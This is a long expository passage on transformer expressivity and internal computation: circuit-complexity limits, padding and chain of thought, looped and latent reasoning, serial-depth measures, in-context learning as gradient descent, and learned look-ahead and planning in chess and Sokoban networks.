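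The weights are fixed if they stay the same from one input to the next, as they normally do after training. The number of sequential steps is fixed if every output is computed through the same number of layers. The mapping is fixed if the same whole input always produces the same output.

| | Same weights | Same number of steps | Same output for the same input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
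| Transformer that writes a chain of thought | Yes | For each token, but not for each answer | Yes, unless it chooses tokens at random |
| Looped transformer | Yes | Only if the number of loops is constant | Yes |

In a feed-forward network, each input passes through every layer once. A transformer that writes a chain of thought also uses the same number of layers for each token, but it reads back what it has written, so a longer chain gives it more computation steps before the answer. In a looped transformer, the number of times the layers repeat can depend on the input.

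Fixed weights and a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs don't rule out any algorithm. A pocket calculator's program never changes and always returns 791 for 412 + 379, but it still adds by carrying digits. A fixed number of steps does limit what a network can compute, because some problems need more steps as their inputs get longer.

### Circuits of constant depth

Theories of transformers usually fix the number of layers and let the input get longer, whereas the depth separations for ReLU networks compare two depths on the same function. These theories compare transformers with the circuits of complexity theory, whose gates each output 0 or 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem at every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length.

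The class AC⁰ contains the problems that a family of constant-depth circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) a certain number of their inputs are 1. One threshold gate can determine whether most of its inputs are 1, which no AC⁰ family can do for all input lengths.

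Three layers of threshold gates can also compute parity (whether the number of ones is odd). The first layer compares the number of ones with each possible count, using one gate for "at least" and one for "at most". The second layer uses AND gates to find the exact count. For the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, the gates for "at least 3" and "at most 3" both output 1, so exactly three bits are 1. A final OR gate outputs 1 if the count is odd. A longer input needs more gates but no more layers.

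Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. A threshold circuit of constant depth can do all the arithmetic in one layer, so stacking a fixed number of layers still gives a circuit of constant depth. The tradeoff in the title is that transformers process all the tokens in a prompt at once, which makes them fast to train but limits how many steps they can take in sequence.

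The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision. For an input of n tokens, each number can have up to a fixed multiple of log n bits, which is enough to record a token's position but not to store a long text in one vector. Earlier proofs that transformers could run any program assumed infinite precision. Real models use a constant number of bits, such as 16 or 32. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that constant precision limits such models to AC⁰, so on long enough inputs they cannot even reliably tell whether most of the bits are 1.

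This limitation is serious only if important problems lie outside TC⁰, which nobody has proved. Theorists generally believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of the input length. If so, no transformer of fixed depth can solve systems of linear equations of every size, or decide whether any given set of if-then rules is consistent. The evidence for this belief is the long failure to find shallow circuits for such problems.

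The limit also applies only to exact solutions on arbitrarily long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when the input is short, and the theorem does not give a length at which any particular model must fail. The theorem also does not cover models that read their own output.

### Why width and padding do not add steps

Extra width does not remove this limit. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows as a power of the input length. The theorem assumes that a simple procedure can generate the weights for every input length. Without a condition like this, the weights could contain answers that no computer could work out.

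Padding a prompt with meaningless tokens, such as dots, gives the model more places to calculate in parallel. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) showed how a transformer can use these tokens to run a circuit. Some tokens stand for gates and others for the wires between them. The transformer uses two of its layers to carry out each layer of the circuit. The first copies each gate's output onto its wires, and the second adds up the values on the wires leading into each new gate.

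If the number of padding tokens can grow as any power of the input length, transformers with constant precision can solve exactly the problems in AC⁰, and those with log precision can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. London and Kanade also proved that constant-precision transformers can solve strictly fewer problems without padding than with it. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that these equivalences hold for both usual mathematical versions of attention and for any width that lets the model distinguish its tokens. Precision and depth were the main factors that changed what a padded model could compute.

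Padding with dots adds no sequential steps because each layer uses only the previous layer's output, at the same token and others. In an 80-layer model, a computation can therefore pass through at most 80 layers in sequence, however many dots are added. The last layer's result for one dot cannot reach the first layer for the next dot, because the input there is a dot regardless of what the model has calculated.

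Padding can still affect what a model learns. When London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers on parity, the models learned it with pause tokens but apparently could not without them.

### Combining 1,024 shuffles in ten rounds

Finding the final order of five objects after a list of shuffles is a simple task that probably lies outside TC⁰. It belongs to NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and depth grows at most with the logarithm of the input length. No transformer of fixed depth can do the task for lists of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, which is another open question.

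Applying the shuffles one at a time takes 1,024 steps for a list of 1,024 shuffles. A network can take fewer steps by combining neighbouring pairs in parallel, because two successive shuffles always amount to a single shuffle. Four shuffles, for example, take two rounds. The notation 23451 means that the new row consists of the old row's second, third, fourth, fifth and first objects.

| | Shuffles |
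|---|---|
| Input | 21345, 23451, 54321, 12354 |
| After round 1 | 13452, 54312 |
| After round 2 | 25413 |

The four shuffles, applied in turn, change ABCDE to BACDE, then ACDEB, then BEDCA, then BEDAC. The combined shuffle 25413 changes ABCDE to BEDAC in one step.

Combining the shuffles in pairs halves their number each round, so 1,024 become 512, then 256, and one remains after 10 rounds. A list of a million needs only 20 rounds. Five objects have 120 possible shuffles, so each combination can be looked up in a table of 14,400 pairs. A single table for all lists of 1,024 shuffles would need 120¹⁰²⁴ entries. The algorithm uses only stored associations, but it can handle long lists because it applies them to earlier results.

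Merrill and Sabharwal proved in the 2025 paper that a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can process n shuffles, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This gives 45 layers for 1,024 shuffles. 32 layers are enough for 64 shuffles, and 80 are enough for 262,144. A model of ordinary depth could therefore handle very long lists, if training produced suitable weights.

A similar method determines whether a road map has a route between two towns. Once the network has computed which pairs of towns are at most four roads apart, it can find the pairs at most eight apart by checking whether some third town is within four roads of both. Each repetition doubles the distance. A 32-layer transformer can do this for 128 towns, but the construction needs n³ padding tokens for n towns, or about two million here.

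They also trained ordinary transformers to track shuffles, using the 60 shuffles of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps. For each network shape, they recorded the longest sequence on which the best training run was at least 95% accurate. The figures below come from the curves they fitted to these results.

| Layers | Width | Shuffles tracked |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 512 | 23 |
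| 6 | 1,024 | 30 |
| 12 | 512 | 55 |
| 24 | 512 | 313 |

The network with 24 layers and a width of 512 has roughly as many weights as the one with 6 layers and a width of 1,024, but it tracks ten times as many shuffles. Adding about 4.8 layers doubled the number of shuffles a network could track, while doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. At that rate, a six-layer network would need a width of more than 500 trillion to track 313 shuffles, although this estimate extrapolates a long way from four tested widths.

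The trained networks needed fewer layers than the formula gives. The formula describes one sufficient design rather than the smallest possible one, and the experiment allowed the networks some errors. The results support a logarithmic relation between length and depth, but they do not show that the networks combined shuffles in pairs.

### Shortcuts that transformers learn

Many tasks with successive steps do not need extra depth. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues studied finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of states. At each step, the current state and the next input symbol determine the new state. They call a network a shortcut if it reproduces the machine's behaviour with far fewer layers than there are symbols in the input.

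Parity needs only one transformer layer, in which attention counts the ones and the MLP checks whether the count is odd. Two layers can track an object that moves left and right along a row with a wall at each end. A constant number of layers is enough for any automaton built from counters that return to zero and memory cells that can be overwritten. This class includes automata that track shuffles of four objects, but not those that track shuffles of five. For every automaton, including those for shuffles of five, it is enough for depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length.

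Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers to simulate 19 automata on sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences, though complicated automata needed deeper networks. The networks could not have done this by storing a table of sequences, because training included at most a million, and an alphabet of just two symbols allows about 10³⁰ sequences of that length.

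The networks did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One network was trained on parity with ones and zeros equally common. It lost accuracy when the proportion of ones changed, and it did poorly on totals that had been rare in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that it counted the ones and then recalled the answer it had memorised for that total. If so, the counting was general but the last step was a lookup table. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training.

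Transformers that learned to write down the state after every symbol and to attend mainly to recent tokens remained perfectly accurate on longer sequences and on sequences with different proportions of ones.

### Writing down intermediate results

A chain of thought adds sequential steps because each written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. In the shuffle task, a model can write the order of the objects after each shuffle. Each forward pass then has to apply only one shuffle to the latest order, which a fixed number of layers can do however long the list of shuffles is. A list of 1,024 shuffles takes 1,024 such steps.

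*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves that a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve if it writes T tokens along the way. The basic idea is that the transformer writes the output of one gate at a time. In the paper's experiments, chains of thought greatly improved accuracy on combining shuffles, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, especially in models with few layers.

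The chain has to be fairly long to help. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer stays in TC⁰ if the chain grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For example, a chain of ten tokens from a vocabulary of two has only 1,024 possible versions, so a circuit could check them all at once instead of waiting for each token. Ten written tokens therefore cannot replace the ten rounds of combining shuffles, in which the network passes on hundreds of results at once. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that chains as long as the input let transformers solve more sequential problems.

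A transformer can be equivalent to a general-purpose computer if its chain of thought has no length limit. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), the written tokens in these proofs typically record the state and memory of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and forward passes carry out its steps. The weights and the number of layers per token stay fixed. The proofs show what a transformer could do with suitable weights, but they don't establish how well a trained model uses its chain.

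### Loops and latent reasoning

Looped transformers add steps without writing any tokens. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that, with enough padding, a transformer that loops a number of times proportional to log n can solve exactly the problems in TC¹, the version of TC⁰ in which depth may grow with log n. The paper extends this result to any fixed power of log n. Such models can solve every problem that becomes fast with enough parallel processors, but probably not every problem in P. Long chains of thought are therefore probably more powerful than a few loops, but they are slower because the model produces tokens one at a time.

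*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that looped transformers can, in the same number of steps, reproduce any chain of thought that involves no random choices. A loop can pass the whole residual stream to the next step, rather than just one token from the vocabulary as in a chain of thought.

Latent-reasoning models work in a similar way. After reading the question, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, and repeats this several times before it answers. This makes longer calculations possible, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether training produces the steps people would expect.

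Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined a three-layer model with six latent vectors. It learned from another version of itself that wrote out its steps, by matching that version's internal state just before the answer. The task was to start from a number and repeatedly calculate

new s = s·x + 1 (mod 50)

with a new value of x each time. For two or three repetitions, the researchers could read the intermediate results from the latent vectors. When they blocked the answer's access to these vectors and the markers around them in the two-step task, accuracy fell to 3.8%. From four repetitions on, they could usually find only the last one or two intermediate results.

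The model's success depended on the modulus. Multiplying s by 25 modulo 50 gives 0 if s is even and 25 if s is odd, so nothing else about s affects later steps. With a prime modulus such as 53, multiplying by any number except zero preserves all the information about s. In tests with prime moduli, accuracy fell and the intermediate results became hard or impossible to read. This suggests that the model had learned to rely on multiplication discarding information, rather than to carry out any number of steps.

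The missing intermediate results are weaker evidence than the lower accuracy, because a network could combine repetitions in pairs, as with shuffles, without calculating each successive value of s. For example, the repetitions with x₂ and x₃ together multiply s by x₂x₃ and add x₃ + 1.

In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found a more general method in another small model. They trained five versions of a four-layer transformer on lists of statements such as "A is B", each followed by a question about which of two candidates could be reached from a starting point. The training puzzles needed 3 to 6 steps and the test puzzles 7 to 12. One version answered directly, one after pause tokens and one after a written proof, while the other two used latent vectors.

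The latent versions did best on the longer puzzles. The direct and pause-token versions relied partly on how many statements led to each candidate, a clue that happened to predict the answer in training. The version that wrote proofs did worst. It often chose its first step by the number of statements leading to and from each option, so writing down steps did not ensure that it chose them soundly.

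To test the latent method, Cheng and Zhang changed a puzzle's correct answer by swapping two links at a particular distance from the start, then moved latent vectors from the altered puzzle to the original. In the version that answered from its latent vectors alone, swaps near the start affected the answer through early vectors, while more distant swaps affected it only through later ones. A search outward from the start would produce this pattern. The model used six latent vectors for puzzles of up to 12 steps, so one vector could cover more than one step.

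Both studies used tiny models trained on a single type of task, and their training methods differed. They show that loops of this kind can produce either a reusable algorithm or a solution that works only in favourable cases, but not which is more common in large models.

### Counting the steps in a forward pass

The theorems describe how depth has to grow, but they don't give the number of sequential operations a particular model can perform. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest chain of basic operations between points that people can read, such as written tokens. A basic operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. Operations that can happen in parallel count as one step.

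A small example network has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two rounds, because both pairs can be added in parallel in the first round and their totals added in the second.

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiplication, ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiplication, two rounds of addition, ReLU | 4 |
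| Output | Multiplication, two rounds of addition | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

For Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google, the same method gives a depth of 11,322 + 20·log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length, the depth is 11,662. It grows slightly with the length of the text because attention adds up values from more tokens, and this method allows only two numbers per addition. A threshold gate accepts any number of inputs at once, so the depth in the TC⁰ theorem stays constant.

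These figures are upper bounds, since an equivalent circuit with fewer steps may exist. An automatic version of the calculation gives 14,856 for the same model because it misses some ways of merging operations. Most of the steps are part of long sums inside each layer, so 11,662 steps does not mean the model can make thousands of successive inferences.

The measure is more useful for comparing designs. A written token restarts the count, because people can read it. If Gemma 3 27B passed on 1,000 latent vectors that nobody could interpret instead of tokens, the bound would rise to more than 11 million. The count depends on a judgement about what people can interpret, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not define precisely.

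### What models solve without written reasoning

Behavioural tests measure how much of this capacity current models use. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 fairly easy competition maths problems and required an immediate answer. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, and 91% when it could write out its reasoning. One problem it solved asked how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, which is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105.

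Accuracy rose to 51% when the prompt either repeated the problem five times or included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well. On generated arithmetic problems, ten repeats raised the model's accuracy from 46% to 60%. Several models, including GPT-4.1, gained little or nothing. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 53% to 68% with repeats but fell to 32% with filler.

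Memorisation could explain some of this success. Greenblatt rejected several well-known problem sets because Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of their problems immediately, regardless of difficulty, which suggested that it had memorised the answers. On the set he used, it solved fewer of the harder problems, as expected if it was calculating. When each problem was repeated five times, it solved about half of the problems that, by its own estimate, would take a strong high-school student three to four minutes.

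Brauer and colleagues found larger gains from filler in models with public weights. When DeepSeek V3 had to solve a short system of equations immediately, filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. Across the filler tokens, intermediate results appeared from earlier to later layers in the same order as in a single forward pass without filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. This agrees with the theory that filler gives a model room for more parallel computation but no extra sequential steps. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because computation at those tokens could not use the question.

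Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues measured the trend over a wider range of tasks in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks, including maths, coding, factual questions and tool use. For each model, they estimated how long people typically need for questions that the model answers correctly half the time without writing out its reasoning. This time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and had doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days.

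Some of the human times were measured, but Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the others. Ward and colleagues therefore also measured difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that another model, o3-mini, needed to solve each question. By this measure, GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days. The tests included some factual recall, so they did not measure reasoning alone. They may also underestimate what models can do, because reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately.

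The three-minute figure measures capability and cannot be converted into a number of internal steps. A person might spend those minutes on several calculations in a row, while a model could recall some of the results or do the calculations in parallel. The upward trend could therefore come from more stored knowledge, better use of width or more steps within each forward pass.

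## Search and learning carried out by fixed weights

A network with fixed weights can compute different functions in different contexts, because one part of its input can determine how it processes the rest. After "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model should output "dog". After "maison → maisons, chat → chats, chien →", the same weights should produce "chiens". This is called in-context learning. The model may be learning something from the examples, or it may be selecting one of many tasks it learned during training. These two possibilities are easier to tell apart on mathematical tasks.

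### Learning a new function from examples

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer of width 256 on lists of inputs and outputs. Each list came from a different linear function f(x) = w·x, where x and w each consist of 20 random numbers. The network had to predict the output for the last input in the list.

On new functions, the transformer was nearly as accurate as least squares, the best possible method for this task. Its squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples, the minimum needed to determine w, and 0.0006 after 40. Always answering zero would give an error of 1. Averaging the outputs of the most similar examples did far worse than the transformer.

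The network must work out each new function from the examples, because looking up the closest function from training would be too inaccurate to explain its results. It saw 32 million functions in training, and the best match among them for a new function would give an error of about 0.2. With only 10,000 training functions, the best match would give an error of about 0.5, yet the network was about as accurate as it was with 32 million. It also performed reasonably well when the example outputs contained noise, or when the last input came from a different region than the examples. These tests do not show how the network works out the function.

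### One learning step per layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that one attention layer without softmax can carry out one step of gradient descent. The step trains a small linear model that exists only in the network's activations, while the network's own weights stay the same.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the rule is y = 2x, and the small model is y = wx with w = 0 at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient step adds 0.1 times the sum of each example's error multiplied by its x. The errors are initially 2 and 4, so the first step gives

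w = 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1.0

The errors are now 1 and 2, so the second step gives

w = 1.0 + 0.1 × (1×1 + 2×2) = 1.5

(Von Oswald and colleagues average over the examples instead of adding them up, so in their notation this learning rate is 0.2.)

The attention layer produces the same predictions without storing w. Each example is a token that holds x and y. Its key is x, its value is the remaining error, and the query is the new input, here 3. The first layer adds 0.1 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 3.0 to the prediction. It also subtracts the prediction made with w = 1.0 from each example's y, which leaves the errors used by the next layer.

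| | Error on (1, 2) | Error on (2, 4) | Implied w | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| After layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The correct answer is 6, and each layer halves the remaining error, so ten layers would give 5.994. Depth here sets the number of learning steps, while width limits how many numbers each example can contain. If the examples were (1, −1) and (2, −2), the same two layers would predict −1.5 and then −2.25, where the correct answer is −3.

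Training can find this solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on random linear functions with ten inputs, and its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. After rescaling, its weights also matched the construction. Outside the range of inputs used in training, the layer and gradient descent lost accuracy in the same way. The worked example shows why gradient descent itself can fail on unfamiliar inputs. If the examples are (2, 4) and (4, 8), the same learning rate is too large, and w jumps from 0 to 4 and back to 0 without approaching 2.

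Trained networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They closely matched a variant of gradient descent that also adjusts the inputs at every layer, shrinking them most in the directions in which they vary most, so that learning proceeds more evenly. When each input x and its output y came in separate tokens, two layers performed only one gradient step, because the first layer copied each output to the token with its input, much like the first step of an induction head.

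Researchers disagree about which method deeper transformers learn. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) argues that they learn gradient descent with a correction called preconditioning. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

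### Whether language models learn this way

All these networks were trained on the kind of task they were later tested on. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that language models learn from ordinary text, which rarely consists of lists of examples from one function. They compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, an open language model.

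Their strongest evidence is that LLaMa's answers changed considerably when they rearranged eight examples of news classification, whereas a gradient step that uses all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. The answers also changed more than the results of training on the examples one at a time, which does depend on order. The two kinds of learning favoured different words too. The ten most likely answers after in-context learning overlapped less with those after gradient descent than with those after in-context learning from the same examples in another order.

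In-context learning was usually more accurate as well. On news classification, gradient descent reached only 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise the task from the examples and then apply what it has already learned about that task. That would be much closer to pattern recognition than to learning a new function.

They also point out that the weights in von Oswald and colleagues' construction are almost all zero, unlike LLaMa's. This is weaker evidence, because the construction specifies only certain products of the weight matrices, and matrices with far fewer zeros can have the same products. The researchers also could not test every part of LLaMa that might contain a small model of its own. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

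Later work has extended the theory to more realistic attention. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, which adjusts how much each example counts. The paper does not settle whether language models trained on text learn this way.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess programs traditionally choose a move by searching through what could follow it. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, combines this search with a transformer that suggests moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the transformer alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The transformer has 15 layers, treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in one forward pass. Even without the search, it is rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

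The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, they made a small change to the position that altered the network's preferred move, then copied the activity at one square from that run into a run on the original position. Copying the activity at the third move's destination, about 70% of the way through the network, reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 unrelated squares had an average effect of only 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

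They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. Setting only the weight that links these two destinations to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero. Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece, such as a knight, moves. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

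Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's activity, to identify the third move's destination. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar but weaker signs of the fifth move, and faint ones of the seventh. The strength of the effect depended on which squares the moves shared. The head that links the third move to the first also helped with later moves, and seemed to respond to the same arrangements of squares wherever they occurred in the sequence. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good lines of play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, so the network seems to take account of both.

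Look-ahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read a provisional move from each layer and found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' three tests gave broadly similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. But the last layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and 87% of the correct solutions required a sacrifice. The network solved 71.7% of these puzzles when the researchers altered the second-to-last layer's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats.

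This network also depends heavily on its last layers. In a tournament between layers, each playing its provisional moves, the rating rose only from 993 at the sixth layer to 1,117 at the twelfth, but then reached 2,268 at the fifteenth. Llama's late layers, by contrast, mostly adjust a prediction that has already begun to form.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how boxes move. Its network is recurrent, meaning it keeps a memory from one move to the next. It runs through its three layers three times before each move.

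For each square, linear probes could read from this memory whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Other probes read the agent's own path.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the agent's memory so that it marked the short route as unused and the long route as the one to take. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these alterations, and after alterations of similar size in random directions.

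| Layer altered | Agent's path | Random | Box's route | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple, and the researchers repeated the alteration to the short route at every step, which may have worked partly like a wall. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a similar network. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. On difficult levels, altering the planned direction of a box changed its actual direction 49% of the time. The alterations tended to fail when the new push would have trapped the box. The success rate was 82.5% when the researchers counted a success if any of the three other directions worked without trapping the box. Altering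 the agent's own path worked only 7% of the time, so the plan seems to consist mainly of box movements.

The plans also improve with time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, its network ran through its layers 15 more times, and the plan in its memory came closer to what the agent eventually did. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six waiting steps, or 54 extra sequential layers of computation, raised the success rate by 4.7%, with a larger benefit on levels with long solutions. When the agent wasn't made to wait, it often walked in circles before pushing a box, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

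Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out how the network builds a plan. Small grids of weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, while obstacles suppress the extension. Suppose a box must move along a corridor from square 3 to square 7, which takes pushes from squares 3, 4, 5 and 6. In a simplified version, the first round marks squares 3 and 6, and the second marks 4 and 5, joining the two halves of the route. Longer routes need more rounds, which would explain why waiting helps.

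It is less clear whether the network searches in the strict sense of comparing several complete plans and choosing the best. Bush and colleagues saw the agent abandon blocked routes and assign boxes to new targets, and describe its method as similar to a search from both ends. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigns values to competing plans, although they have low confidence in this negative result. The network could also be improving a single plan step by step, which would explain most of the evidence.

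### How much the pattern account can explain

A defender of the pattern-recognition view could reply that these networks still only match patterns, in board positions or in lists of examples. Cruz accepts that the chess experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might recognise a type of attack, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a line for the rook, and have learned that such attacks end on a certain square. A probe could then find the third move, and disrupting that square would disrupt the recognition. The preference for safe moves also looks like a learned rule of thumb that is right in most positions but wrong in these puzzles.

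The reply also works for single steps in the other cases. A grid of weights that extends a route is a template for a few neighbouring squares. An attention layer that performs a gradient step multiplies the new input by each example, as a kernel does, and adds up the results. However, the examples come from the current input and their errors come from the previous layer, so the layer is no longer comparing the new input with templates acquired in training.

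Sokoban is harder still to explain as a fixed set of responses to positions. When the agent waits, its plan improves and it solves more levels, even though the board, and therefore any fixed response to it, stays the same. Altering the plan also changes what the agent does many moves later. After the researchers replaced the network's final layers with probes, the rest of the network solved a 13 × 17 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids. The pattern account can explain these findings only if patterns can operate on the network's own intermediate results, for as many rounds as the problem needs, and it then describes an algorithm built from pattern-matching steps.

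The evidence comes from very favourable settings. Linear functions, chess and Sokoban all have exact rules, and in both games the player sees the whole board. Leela's training data came from games in which a search program chose the moves, so the network learned to imitate the results of looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues also selected positions in which look-ahead was likely to matter. The Sokoban network's layout matches the grid of the game, which makes it easier to store a plan square by square. Bush and colleagues report some signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a non-recurrent network, but say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment. Researchers have nothing as convenient as a board on which to look for a language model's plans, and the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a much more limited example of planning.

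## Tests that separate pattern matching from general methods

The Sokoban network that solved a larger level than any in its training passed a behavioural test, which doesn't require access to a network's weights. In such tests, researchers take a problem the network can solve and either change something a general method would ignore, such as the names in a word problem, or make the problem larger without changing the method needed to solve it. If the network relies on familiar wording or stored answers, its accuracy should fall. To interpret the result, researchers also need a definition of which problems count as familiar.

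### Interchangeable fragments

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching by which parts of an input the training data shows to be interchangeable. Their definition applies to tasks that turn a sequence of tokens into one output token. Two fragments at the same positions are functionally k-equivalent if the training data meets two conditions:

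- At least k pairs of training inputs are identical except that one input contains the first fragment and the other contains the second.
- The two inputs in every such pair have the same output.

The coverage of the training data is the set of all inputs that we can reach from a training input by swapping equivalent fragments any number of times. Pattern matching means generalising by such swaps, so it cannot extend beyond the coverage.

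For example, suppose Carol is Ann's mother, Bob's aunt and Dan's boss, but her name never appears in the data. A network trains on the four answers in the table. With k = 1, only one of the other five questions is in the coverage.

| | Birthplace | Employer | Hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's mother | Oslo | Railway | Not covered |
| Bob's aunt | Oslo | Covered | Not covered |
| Dan's boss | Not covered | Not covered | Chess |

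"Ann's mother" and "Bob's aunt" have the same birthplace, so the network can swap them and infer that Bob's aunt works for the railway. Nothing in the data connects either of them to Dan's boss. One more training example, that Dan's boss comes from Oslo, would bring all the remaining questions into the coverage. A shared birthplace could be a coincidence. A higher k guards against this by requiring more answers in common.

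Chang and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 from scratch on two-step tasks of this form, with 50 tokens and a random table of answers for each step. Accuracy rose fastest on questions with a lot of evidence that the fragments were interchangeable. It stayed at about 2%, the same as guessing, on questions outside the coverage. No method could have done better on those questions, because the missing entries were random.

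A learner of this kind provably needs about n^c training examples for a task with n tokens, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k. The measured value of c was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens required almost five times as many examples. The exponent was almost the same for models with between 68 million and 1.5 billion weights, so a larger network did not make up for missing data.

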